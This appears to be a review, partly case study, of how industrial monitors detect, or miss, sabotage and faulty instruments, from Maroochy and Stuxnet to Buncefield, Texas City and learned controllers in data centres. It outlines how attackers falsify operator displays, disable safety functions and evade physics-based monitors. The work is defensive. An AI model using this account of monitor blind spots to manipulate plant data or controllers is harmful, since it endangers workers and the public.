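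In *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026) directly tested whether a monitor can identify the cause of a sensor deviation. They simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments for pressure, temperature and flow. The readings partly duplicate one another because the flows from the four wells must add up to the total, and pressure and flow are physically related. A reference model, fitted only to normal data, checked twelve such relationships. A classifier then used the residuals, the weather and the pattern of affected sensors to choose between normal operation, a faulty instrument, weather and attack.

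With the alarm threshold set for one false alarm every 20 days, the results were as follows:

| Cause | Detected within the three-day run | Median detection delay | Cause correct at the alarm | Cause correct six hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty instrument | 91% | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Weather | 96% | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

The monitor detected attacks soonest but was worst at recognising them as attacks, because the alarm came before there was much evidence about the cause. Most of the useful information came from the physical relationships. Without any reference model, the average F1 across the four categories fell from 0.82 to 0.58.

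Slow changes were among the hardest to classify. Once a deviation was large enough to see, the classifier identified the right cause for 48% of the six-hour periods with a drifting instrument, 57% of those with a gradual attack, and all of those with a stuck instrument. The simulation was designed so that the slow cases would be hard, with a single drifting sensor and a single slowly falsified one producing much the same readings. That assumption about the readings seems realistic to me, though real plants may offer other clues.

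The researchers also compared ways of responding, using illustrative costs in which a missed attack had by far the highest cost. Acting on the most likely cause cost about twice as much as treating every alarm as an attack, because it dismissed 58% of attacks as faults or weather. Sending unclear cases to an analyst cost less than either, and waiting six hours before deciding cost less still. By their figures, waiting is no longer worthwhile if each extra hour of an attack costs more than about 0.4% to 0.8% of the full cost of missing it. If damage builds up evenly, waiting is worthwhile for an attack that takes more than about eleven days to do all its harm, but not for one that takes less than five.

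The frozen reference model also had to fit the plant. When the researchers moved the whole system to a simulated site with different wells, a warmer climate and noisier instruments, the system labelled every alarm an attack. Refitting the reference model to normal data from the new site fixed this, but required 180 days of data, from 60 three-day runs. A plant that has aged considerably may need a similar refit, and someone would again have to vouch for the data.

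When the attacker knew the physical relationships, the monitor flagged 45% of attacks, compared with about 8% expected by chance, but classified only 2% as attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues think it flagged that many only because their simulated attacker ignored the delay before temperatures respond.

Wear does not reverse, which can help reveal manipulation. *ConfGuard* (2026) uses this to check predictions of a machine's remaining life before they reach an AI system that plans maintenance. From one operating cycle to the next, the remaining life can fall by at most one cycle, and it should never rise. The monitor scores departures from this rule against the machine's own history. Checking only that each prediction lies within a plausible range misses manipulation that hides wear until the machine fails. Repairs extend a machine's life, so a monitor like this presumably also needs accurate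 maintenance records.

A plant's software logs may contain evidence that is missing from its sensor readings. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that manage solar panels, batteries and other small power sources in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*. They argue that measurements alone are a weak basis for identifying an incident's cause, because methods based on physical laws handle real-world noise poorly and classifiers have too few recorded failures to learn from. Their method starts with the measurement named in an incident report, traces where the software got that value and which commands it influenced, then compares the logged events with known patterns of faults and attacks.

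The method was tested on five case studies, including false data, undetected faults, corrupted computer memory and a scenario designed to show how the method can reach the wrong conclusion. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The analysis begins only after someone has reported an incident, so it cannot shorten the detection delay, but it could help engineers decide whether recent data are safe for retraining.

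## Case reports of sabotage

Case reports of sabotage are weaker evidence about detection delays than experiments are. In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew when each manipulation began because they had started it themselves. Investigators of real sabotage have to infer the starting date from surviving records, and they may never be sure that sabotage caused the damage. However, some case reports cover manipulations that lasted for months or years, which few experiments do.

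### Maroochy Shire: sabotage mistaken for a bad installation

In early 2000, Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, had a new radio system for controlling its sewers. A central computer exchanged messages with 142 pumping stations. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the system never recorded more than three or four faults a day until late January, when the number rose sharply. Pumps stopped responding, and stations lost contact with the central computer. Some alarms went off for no reason, and others failed to go off.

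Staff noticed the faults straight away but took much longer to find the cause. The council suspected the new system and called back the contractor that had installed it. The engineer in charge of the sewers later observed that it was easier at first to blame installation errors. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that the faults continued after the contractor had reinstalled all the software and checked the system. Pump settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced by itself.

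The system kept no log of its messages, so in early February the contractor installed a program to record all radio traffic. On 16 March the contractor's engineers confirmed that a person was causing the faults. By the laboratory's timeline, that was 57 days after the first faults and 37 days after logging began.

False messages seemed to come from pumping station 14, but when the investigator visited the station, it was working properly. He changed its number to 3, so any later message numbered 14 had to be false. Like a watermark, this check worked only while the intruder did not know about it, and the intruder soon switched to another number.

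The central computer could no longer control the pumps properly, so the council sent workers to run them by hand, but they could not keep up. On 26 March, ten days after the engineers had confirmed sabotage, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed into a residential area and a tidal canal. Police arrested a former site supervisor of the contractor four weeks later. By then the problems had compounded so much that the number of faults did not return to normal until October.

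A statistical monitor could easily have detected the change. A running total of each day's faults above four would have stayed at zero until late January and then climbed. But the staff already knew about the faults, so they would have learned little from this alarm. A monitor of the district's total sewage flow would probably have missed even the spill, which equaled about half an hour of average flow.

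The engineers lacked a record of every command, which they could have compared with the commands that operators had sent. The engineer in charge of the sewers later recommended keeping such a record. Idaho National Laboratory also lists early signs outside the process data, including equipment missing from the contractor's stock and an unfamiliar car near the pumping stations.

Even with logs, it was hard to tell which messages were sabotage. At the trial, the defendant argued that malfunctions or staff errors could have caused some of them. Two engineers testified that some of the odd messages came from maintenance staff trying to repair the damage. The case record on Queensland Judgments lists 30 convictions, six of which the appeal court set aside in May 2002.

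### Stuxnet: damage among ordinary breakdowns

Stuxnet was malware that targeted Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriched uranium in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Breakdowns were already routine there. The malware reached the plant in 2007, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, which attributes it to the United States and Israel. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) distinguishes two forms of sabotage. The earlier was meant to damage the centrifuges by raising the gas pressure inside them, and the later by changing their speed. Meanwhile, the operators saw false data that made the centrifuges look healthy.

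The number of centrifuges Stuxnet broke is uncertain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, but they could not confirm that the plant used the types of motor drive Stuxnet affected. A bad batch of parts could also have caused the breakages. Langner agrees that the problems in the inspectors' reports could in theory have had another cause.

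Officials close to the inspectors put the usual failure rate at up to 10% a year. The plant had at most 8,692 centrifuges installed, so up to about 72 a month might have failed without sabotage. The main losses seem to have happened between mid-November and late January. A thousand failures in that time would be more than five times the usual maximum, so counting broken centrifuges would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

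The same losses spread over two years would have been less obvious, at about 42 extra failures a month. Centrifuges probably did not fail independently. Langner explains that when several centrifuges in the same group shut down, the gas pressure in the group rises, which can cause further trouble. Failures would then come in clusters, making the normal monthly count much more erratic and a moderate increase harder to detect. If failures were independent, the count would typically vary by only eight or nine, and an increase of 42 would still stand out.

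The staff were also used to breakdowns. Iran could make centrifuges faster than they broke, and the plant kept running while workers replaced the broken ones. A grey dot on the control screens marked each centrifuge that the system had isolated because of a fault. Langner points out that grey dots are visible even in official press photographs from 2008.

Problems in one section of the plant did not show up in its total output. The number of centrifuge groups enriching uranium in that section fell from 12 in June 2009 to six in November, and by February 2010 inspectors found that Iran had disconnected 11 of the section's 18 groups. But the plant's total production rate rose significantly between November and February. Efficiency later fell, as Iran used more uranium gas per unit of output, but Albright and colleagues do not know whether Stuxnet was responsible.

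The changes in speed were abrupt and brief, but the damage could build up over months. Albright and colleagues describe a 15-minute change, followed about four weeks later by a 50-minute one. The cycle then repeated after another four weeks. Someone who read an independent speed gauge once a day at a random time would have had less than a 5% chance of catching either change in a given cycle.

An independent gauge that took readings continuously would probably have revealed Stuxnet's changes at once, even with a stateless test. A monitor that got its data from the compromised controllers would have received false readings. Watermarking can expose replayed readings, but it would not have solved this problem because Stuxnet also controlled the commands.

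Stuxnet went undetected for three years. According to Zero Day, it was discovered only after it had spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash. The discovery did further damage because Iranian engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment.

### Fast16: errors in the calculations

Some sabotage never reaches a plant's sensors. Fast16 is malware from 2005 that became public only in April 2026. SentinelOne's *fast16*, the first detailed analysis, found that the malware was designed to introduce small, systematic errors into engineering calculations. Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the programs it affected, both of which simulate events such as vehicle crashes and explosions. Symantec concluded that the malware falsified simulations of high-explosive detonations, almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

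Nobody has reported any physical damage from fast16. Its apparent purpose was to make engineers believe that a working design had failed, so that they would waste time trying to fix it. Albright told Zero Day that the engineers would probably not have found the results unusual if the malware had lowered the correct values by only 1% to 5%. He considers Iran the most likely target.

A plant monitor cannot detect this kind of sabotage, because no physical process changes. Repeating the simulation would not help either, since averaging many runs reduces random errors but not systematic ones. SentinelOne points out that checking the calculations on a separate system would have defeated the sabotage. That system had to be one that fast16 had not reached, because fast16 spread to other computers on the same network, and those would have given the same wrong answer. A physical experiment could also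 have served as a check, but Albright believes that by then the Iranian programme was relying on simulations alone.

It is unclear whether the victims ever discovered fast16. Someone uploaded a copy to a public virus-scanning site in October 2017, and a researcher found it there in 2019. Only one of the site's scanners had flagged the file, and with limited confidence. The researcher and a colleague tried for years to decipher it and succeeded with the help of AI.

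A controller trained on a simulated plant could be vulnerable to similar sabotage. If the simulation were wrong by a few per cent, the controller might learn a slightly wrong rule. The real plant's readings would then differ persistently from the simulation's predictions, which would give engineers an independent check that fast16's victims seem to have lacked. But engineers expect some mismatch from any approximate model and might ignore this one.

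### Tampering with alarms and safety systems

Saboteurs may also target equipment meant to prevent accidents. In 2017, malware called Triton targeted a plant's safety system, which shuts the process down when conditions become dangerous. An unplanned shutdown led to the malware's discovery.

Langner notes that protection systems serve no purpose in normal operation. Tampering with one may therefore leave every reading and residual unchanged, so a process monitor would have nothing to detect until the plant needs protection. If the tampering stops a safety system from acting, an accident may be the first sign of it.

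In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA and other US agencies reported that a group linked to Iran had been tampering with programmable logic controllers since at least March 2026. These small industrial computers run equipment such as pumps and valves. The group disrupted controllers in several sectors, including water and energy, and some victims suffered operational disruption and financial losses.

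The intruders altered control programs and falsified the data on operators' screens. The changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without alerting operators. At one site, the altered program retained the instructions for later stages of the process but overrode those that kept conditions within safe limits. A monitor that only checked whether the process was running normally could easily have missed this.

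A more direct check is to compare the program in the controller with a trusted copy. This works well for a hand-written program, because any unapproved difference is suspicious. For a learned controller that updates itself every night, the operator would need a protected record of each approved update.

Tampering can also last long after its discovery. The same agencies describe an earlier campaign that began in November 2023 and compromised at least 75 devices. In July 2026, they reported that malicious programs from that campaign were still being found. Either some owners had never noticed the programs or nobody had removed them.

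### Abrupt interference

Other intruders act abruptly. On 7 April 2025, hackers opened a floodgate at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway. Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025) reports that they released 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone detected the attack. That is about 7.2 million litres, nine times the volume of the Maroochy spill, but the consequences were much milder. *Hackers breach Norwegian dam, open valve at full capacity* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the flow barely exceeded the minimum that the dam had to release anyway, and that nobody was in danger.

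This attack should have been easy to detect. The valve opened fully, so an alarm that compared its position with the operators' last command would have gone off at once, unless the intruders had also falsified the reported position. The limits from detection theory hardly matter for such a large change. The attack presumably went unnoticed for four hours because no one checked the dam more often.

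In the summer of 2026, hackers attacked water systems in several US states. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some took their systems offline and switched to manual operation. By late August, suspicion had fallen on groups linked to Iran, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported. People outside the plants soon knew that something was wrong, and the utilities had manual operation as a fallback.

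Intruders may also have access to a controller for some time before they use it to cause harm. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA and other agencies, August 2026) describes intruders who were studying industrial controllers in the United States and testing ways to interfere with them. They used AI to write tools that looked like legitimate monitoring software. The agencies believe the intruders were preparing to disrupt infrastructure later.

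A process monitor would have had little to detect at this stage. The agencies instead recommend looking for unusual network activity, such as connections outside working hours, and for configuration changes that match no work order. An operator who finds such evidence may be able to act before any physical change begins, in which case the process monitor's detection delay would not matter.

ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, on an Iran-linked group that has changed its methods. In 2023 the group was putting slogans on operators' screens. It has since moved on to rewriting control programs and falsifying the values that operators see. A false tank level is harder to notice than a slogan, and operators may trust it for a long time.

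### What the public record leaves out

All these accounts omit sabotage that nobody has recognised, which probably makes slow manipulation look rarer than it is. Suppose that half of all abrupt attacks become public but only one in twenty slow ones does. A public record of ten abrupt attacks and one slow one would then correspond to about twenty of each. Nobody knows the real proportions, so counts of public cases cannot show how common slow sabotage is.

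Even recognised attacks are often missing from public records. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) covers only malicious incidents that were both disclosed and documented, and notes that no comprehensive public collection existed. The Australian Water Association's *Beyond digital protecting public health from water sector cybersecurity risks* says many attacks go unreported because of gaps in mandatory reporting laws.

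Stuxnet and fast16 suggest that evidence can be publicly available for years before anyone understands it. Langner reports that someone submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a virus-scanning site in 2007 but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Fast16 was on such a site for about eight and a half years before its purpose became public. SentinelOne suspects that other important samples are still in such collections, classed as old but interesting.

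The record also leaves out successes, because if a monitor catches a false reading on the first day and an engineer corrects it, there may be no damage and no published report. None of the accounts above describes a statistical monitor of the process exposing slow sabotage. This does not show that such monitors fail, since the plants may not have had one, and Maroochy's system did not even log its messages.

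The Australian Water Association lists a 2021 incident in Oldsmar, Florida, in which an attacker supposedly raised the dose of sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, at a water plant. That account is disputed, and the attack may not have happened. If it didn't, people made the opposite mistake from the one at Maroochy, where they at first took sabotage for an ordinary fault.

Even in well-documented cases, the delay before detection can be uncertain. Idaho National Laboratory dates the first sabotage at Maroochy to late January, while Abrams and Weiss date the offences from 9 February and the acts behind the convictions from about 28 February. Engineers confirmed a human cause on 16 March, so the delay was 57, 36 or 17 days, depending on the starting point. The February dates may partly reflect when evidence became available, since logging began around 9 February. Most accounts put the spill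 at 800,000 litres, but the Australian Water Association puts it at "millions of litres".

None of these cases involved a learned controller whose training data had been poisoned, so they provide no direct evidence of how long such a controller could run unnoticed. The industrial controllers followed rules written by engineers, and fast16 altered calculations rather than a controller.

Maroochy is perhaps the closest guide to how people might react to sabotage of a learned controller. Its control system was new, so staff had little experience of how it normally behaved and could easily blame its faults on the recent installation. Engineers who had just installed a learned controller would be in a similar position, and they might respond to odd behaviour by retraining it. Retraining on poisoned records would not fix the problem, just as reinstalling the software did not fix it at Maroochy.

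## Case reports of accidents from faulty instruments

Official accident inquiries can often establish to the minute when a reading became false, which investigators of sabotage rarely can. The plant's computers usually log the readings, and investigators can later test the instruments and calculate the true values. A false tank level has the same effect on an operator or a controller whether the gauge failed or somebody altered its output. Accident reports are therefore good evidence of how long people had to notice a false reading and what else could have warned them.

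### Texas City: a falling reading in an overfilled tower

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a 52-metre distillation tower had pumped flammable liquid into it for about three hours while little or none came out. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the liquid level shown on the operators' screens with the actual level in the tower.

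| Time | Displayed level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 am | 2.6 m (93% of the instrument's range) | 20 m |
| 11:50 am | 2.6 m (88%) | 30 m |
| 12:42 pm | 2.4 m (80%) | 43 m |
| 1:04 pm | 2.4 m (78%) | 48 m |

The instrument covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom of the tower. Once the liquid rose above that span, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth. Hydrocarbons become less dense as they warm, so the reading fell while the tower filled.

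The night shift had already overfilled the tower. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 am and stayed on until the explosion, so it could give no further warning. A second, independent alarm, set slightly higher, failed to sound, and nobody noticed. The day shift restarted the feed at 9:51 am and kept the outlet valve closed after a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full. Liquid spilled over the top at 1:14 pm, and the vapour exploded six minutes later. The time to harm was about three and a half hours from the restart, or ten hours from the first alarm.

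The operator believed the falling reading because the level normally dropped as the tower heated up. The second alarm did not sound, which seemed to confirm the reading. Workers could not check the liquid by eye because the sight glass had been too dirty to use for years. Staff had reported problems with both the glass and the level instrument before the restart, but supervisors postponed repairing the instrument because they thought there was too little time.

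The flow readings contradicted the level reading. At 10:10 am they showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving it. The actual outflow was probably zero, but even these readings implied that four-fifths of the feed was staying in the tower. Between 11:16 am and 12:42 pm the actual level rose by about a quarter of a metre a minute, fast enough to cross the level instrument's whole range in six minutes. A mass balance, which compares what goes in with what comes out, would probably have exposed the false level reading within minutes.

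Nobody calculated a mass balance. The two flows were displayed on separate screens, the control system did not compare them, and the start-up procedure had no step for the operator to do so. The CSB notes that British regulators had recommended mass balance summaries in 1997, after a similar weakness contributed to an explosion at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, Wales.

At 12:41 pm the pressure in the tower rose. The crew blamed overheating, which had raised the pressure in earlier start-ups, so they vented some gas and reduced the heating. The operator was also concerned that no liquid was leaving the tower and began to open the outlet valve, but liquid did not start to flow out until 12:59. The outflow made things worse at first, because the hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower expanded until they overflowed. An alarm half an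 hour before the overflow might therefore have come too late, but one at 10 am would have given the crew more than three hours.

A monitor trained on data from past start-ups might not have helped, because it could have learned to treat an overfilled tower as normal. In 15 of the last 19 start-ups, including this one, the liquid had risen above the instrument's range, and the high-level alarm had been on for more than 50 hours in total. The engineers and supervisors had access to the start-up records but told investigators they were unaware of the pattern.

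### Buncefield: a gauge that stopped moving

Early on 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. *Buncefield*, a report the Competent Authority (Britain's regulators of major accident hazards) published after the criminal trials, explains how both of the tank's safeguards failed.

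The Buncefield tank held 6 million litres and had been filling since the previous evening. A stock check that ended at about 1:30 am found nothing abnormal, according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board. At 3:05 am the gauge stuck, while petrol kept flowing in at about 550,000 litres an hour. The Board calculated that the tank was full by about 5:20 am, and the vapour exploded at 6:01. The supervisors had about two and a quarter hours to notice the fault before the tank overflowed.

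The gauge had three high-level alarms, but all depended on the stuck reading, so none could sound. A separate switch was supposed to sound an alarm and stop the flow if the petrol rose too high. It worked only if a padlock held its test lever in position. The contractor's staff thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it, so a routine test could leave the switch disabled.

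The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. They had one screen for all the tanks and could see full details of only one tank at a time. That night, the window for the overfilling tank was at or near the back of a stack of windows.

After the gauge stuck, about 1.2 million litres of petrol, a fifth of the tank's capacity, flowed in before the tank overflowed, and the reading did not change. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. Ten minutes of filling added about 1.5% of the tank's capacity, so a program with access to the filling data could have caught the fault early.

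The supervisors could not easily have made this comparison themselves, because they had no flow reading for the pipeline filling the tank. In theory they could have calculated the flow from how fast the level rose, but only by relying on the same gauge. A mass balance is an independent check only if the flow measurement does not come from the instrument being checked.

As an additional, cruder check, they sometimes set an alarm clock to remind them that a tank was nearly full. The clock would still go off if a gauge stuck, but they needed a reliable estimate of the flow to set it correctly. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose to about 900,000 litres an hour, and they did not know.

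The gauge had also stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. They recorded only some of these faults, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. A count would have shown that the gauge was unreliable well before the accident.

Even after a timely alarm, stopping the flow would have taken time, because the emergency stop button on the screen had never been connected and the control room would have had to telephone another terminal. Cameras recorded vapour around the tank from 5:38 am, but nobody pressed the fire alarm until 6:01, after tanker drivers and members of the public had noticed the cloud. The alarm started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour.

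### Washington Metro: a train that disappeared

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the collision to a track circuit that had stopped detecting trains (*Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains*, 2010).

A track circuit sends an electrical signal along the rails from one end of a section to a receiver at the other. A train's wheels divert the signal, and when it doesn't reach the receiver, the control system treats the section as occupied. In the faulty circuit, the electronics produced a stray signal that resembled the real one, so the section appeared empty even with a train in it.

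According to the Board's findings, reproduced in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, the fault began on 17 June, when workers replaced part of the circuit and increased the transmitter's power. It lasted five days. The front of a train travelling at the maximum speed of 89 km/h would cross the 225-metre section and reach the next circuit in about nine seconds, which is presumably why there was no collision sooner.

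On 22 June, a train lost its speed commands and stopped inside the faulty section. Its driver assumed that it was too close to the train ahead. The system had briefly held the following train's permitted speed at zero, but raised it to the maximum at 4:57:20 pm. The trains collided about 48 seconds later. The second driver used the emergency brake, but the stopped train came into full view too late to avoid a collision, so any useful warning had to come during the previous five days.

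The control centre's software already compared neighbouring circuits and raised an alarm if a section appeared empty when the sections around it indicated a passing train. It raised about 3,000 of these alarms a week and another 5,000 for sections that appeared occupied when no train was there, an average of one alarm every 76 seconds. The software classed them as minor and deleted any that staff had not acknowledged within a minute. IEEE Spectrum's *US safety board determines DC metro crash was failure* describes how such alarms came to seem like minor issues that required no action.

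About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits caused most of the alarms. Counting alarms for each circuit could have helped staff pick out one that had just begun to fail.

The part of the system that set train speeds used only the current state of each circuit. A train can leave a section only by moving into a neighbouring one, so earlier readings could have revealed that a train had disappeared. The control centre's display did keep track of trains, but it also showed many false ones, which the software created and deleted at a rate of more than 1,000 a week. If every circuit under a train appeared empty for 30 seconds, the software removed the train without an alarm, so it could have removed a real train too.

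The NTSB concluded that a better test of the circuit would have exposed the fault. After the collision, investigators laid a conductor across the rails to imitate a train's wheels. The circuit missed it in the middle and detected it intermittently at the receiver end, but it did detect it at the transmitter end, so a test there alone would have found nothing wrong.

The Metro had developed a more thorough test after two near-collisions at Rosslyn station in 2005, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. Tyson (2010) reported that two work crews had been at the Fort Totten site in the five days before the collision and could have found the fault with this test.

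The Rosslyn fault had lasted much longer. Metro's own archived data showed that the circuit there had been malfunctioning since at least 1988, the first year with records and 17 years before the near-collisions. The fault went undetected for so long because no one had looked for it in that data.

### How far the comparison with manipulation goes

The Buncefield gauge froze, and the Texas City level reading fell when it should have risen. An attacker could instead adapt to the monitor by making a tank level reading rise slightly too slowly. A mass balance would still limit the error if the attacker could not also falsify the flow reading, but the limit might be loose. At Texas City, the outflow reading was wrong by about a fifth of the feed even without an attacker, and a monitor that had to tolerate errors that large could miss a small, deliberate one.

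Choosing the right check is also easier after an accident, when investigators know which instrument failed. A plant trying to prevent one would have to check all its important instruments all the time. The Metro's thousands of weekly alarms show what can happen when many of them are unreliable.

None of the three accidents involved a learned controller. People controlled the levels in the tower and the tank, and the Metro's speed commands followed fixed rules. A learned controller given only the same false readings would have had no better information than the operators. One that also received the flow readings at Texas City might have learned how flow relates to the level, but these accidents provide no evidence that it would have.

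### Longview: accurate measurements without repairs

In a more recent accident, the available measurements correctly showed the danger. On 26 May 2026, a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and released about 3.4 million litres of hot, caustic liquid, killing 11 workers. CSB's *US Chemical Safety Board issues update on investigation* (2026) reports that an inspection ten months before the failure had found that large parts of the tank's steel shell were thinner than the calculated safe minimum.

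The inspection report called the tank unfit for continued service without repairs, according to Packaging Dive, and the company had it inspected again in October 2025 and February 2026. OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) reports the CSB's finding that the company did none of the recommended internal inspections or shell repairs before the tank failed. The company's president objected that the update left out important facts about the company's actions.

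The CSB has not yet determined the cause of the failure and expects to publish its final report in spring 2027. If the thinning caused it, a monitor that detected the wear sooner would have helped only if the company had acted on the warning.

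## Learned controllers in service: monitoring, alarms and fallback

Several companies now let learned controllers run physical equipment, mostly to save energy. They explain how they limit these controllers and how operators can switch them off, but they publish much less about how anyone would notice one slowly getting worse.

### Data-centre cooling

From 2016, Google's software recommended cooling settings to the operators of its data centres, who applied them manually. The operators found this laborious, so Google let the software change the settings directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how this works. Every five minutes, neural networks take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software rejects any action that would break a safety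 constraint or in which it has low confidence. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a second set of constraints before carrying it out.

If the controller violates a constraint, the cooling system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. During the first nine months of direct control, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline rose from 12% to around 30%.

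*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning because it might be a form of predictive control, but a later paper by DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane describes its own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to Google's. The label matters little for monitoring, since either way the system learns its predictions from data that somebody could corrupt.

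Meta has used a controller trained by reinforcement learning to set the airflow in some of its data centres since 2021. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the controller was trained on a simulated data centre. The air supplied to the servers must stay between 18°C and 30°C. In the pilot, the controller cut the fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres. Neither article describes a fallback or a check for drift.

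Equinix, which rents out space in data centres, uses a learned controller for temperature and humidity at several sites. In *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, Benitez (2026) explains that every recommendation passes through a gateway, separate software that blocks settings outside safe limits. The gateway also reports each rejection to the model so that the model learns not to make similar recommendations. No person has to approve the changes. Benitez argues that technicians no longer have time to look at dashboards, which makes them less likely to notice a slow change.

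The most detailed public test took place in a commercial data centre in China. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms. The operator let it control four cooling units per room at first, then six, and finally all ten or eleven, while conventional controllers ran the rest. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the learned controller reduced the ratio of cooling energy to server energy by 14% to 21%, and the cold aisles never exceeded their 25°C limit.

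### Commercial buildings and chemical plants

Learned controllers are less common in ordinary buildings. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling and concluded that field demonstrations are rare and adoption is limited.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the better-documented demonstrations, a joint project with Trane. A learned controller ran for three months at each of two sites, a university and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It cut energy use by 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The controller had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting temperatures, flows and other measurements. It was guaranteed to meet the constraints on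 its actions, but it could meet the others only to the extent that its predictions were accurate.

Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's conventional one, so that both worked in similar weather. This kept the fallback in regular use and provided a continuing comparison that could help reveal a deteriorating controller. If a chiller wears out, energy use should rise on both kinds of day, but if only the learned controller has gone wrong, energy use should rise only on the days it runs. A false temperature reading could mislead both controllers, so the comparison might not reveal it.

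The longest record of direct control comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by ENEOS Materials, formerly part of JSR. The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation tower. Operators used to adjust two of the tower's valves about every 15 minutes because conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat. In early 2022, a controller from the automation company Yokogawa ran the tower for 35 days without operators taking over. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant formally adopted the controller after almost a year of field testing, during which the controller cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control.

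Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, describes how the plant introduced its learned controller. Engineers trained it on a simulator. For the next six months it only gave advice, and operators entered the settings they accepted. It then took direct control within rule-based limits, while the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active. Operators can still stop it and return to conventional control. An ENEOS manager said it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

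Yokogawa has also installed several cooperating controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they directly control acid gas removal. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa connected the controllers to the existing control system to use its safety functions, and that the installation is still under evaluation.

The evidence for power systems is thinner. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (Lee, 2026), the head of the security company Dragos writes that operators of electric grids and other plants are moving AI from support roles into the control loop. He says some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms, but he names no installations.

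### Does performance decline?

Published results differ on whether a learned controller must keep learning. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings* compared a controller that kept learning with one that did not, and found that the fixed one got significantly worse over time. ENEOS kept using the same model after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The ENEOS tower has a stable purpose and may change less than a building whose occupants come and go.

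The Trane trials documented that chillers lose capacity over months or years as scale and dirt build up, then recover at once when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift too. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it should be the same temperature as the water in the shared pipe downstream, but Luo and colleagues found that the two sensors sometimes disagreed. The disagreement once changed abruptly because somebody had recalibrated the chiller sensors. A monitor would have to account for such jumps as well as the drift.

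The controller retrained every day on all the data collected so far and learned to compensate for some of the miscalibration. This is useful when the error is harmless, but the controller also comes to treat a lasting false reading as normal. Zhan and colleagues suggest retraining every few months instead, which would give engineers more time to examine the new data.

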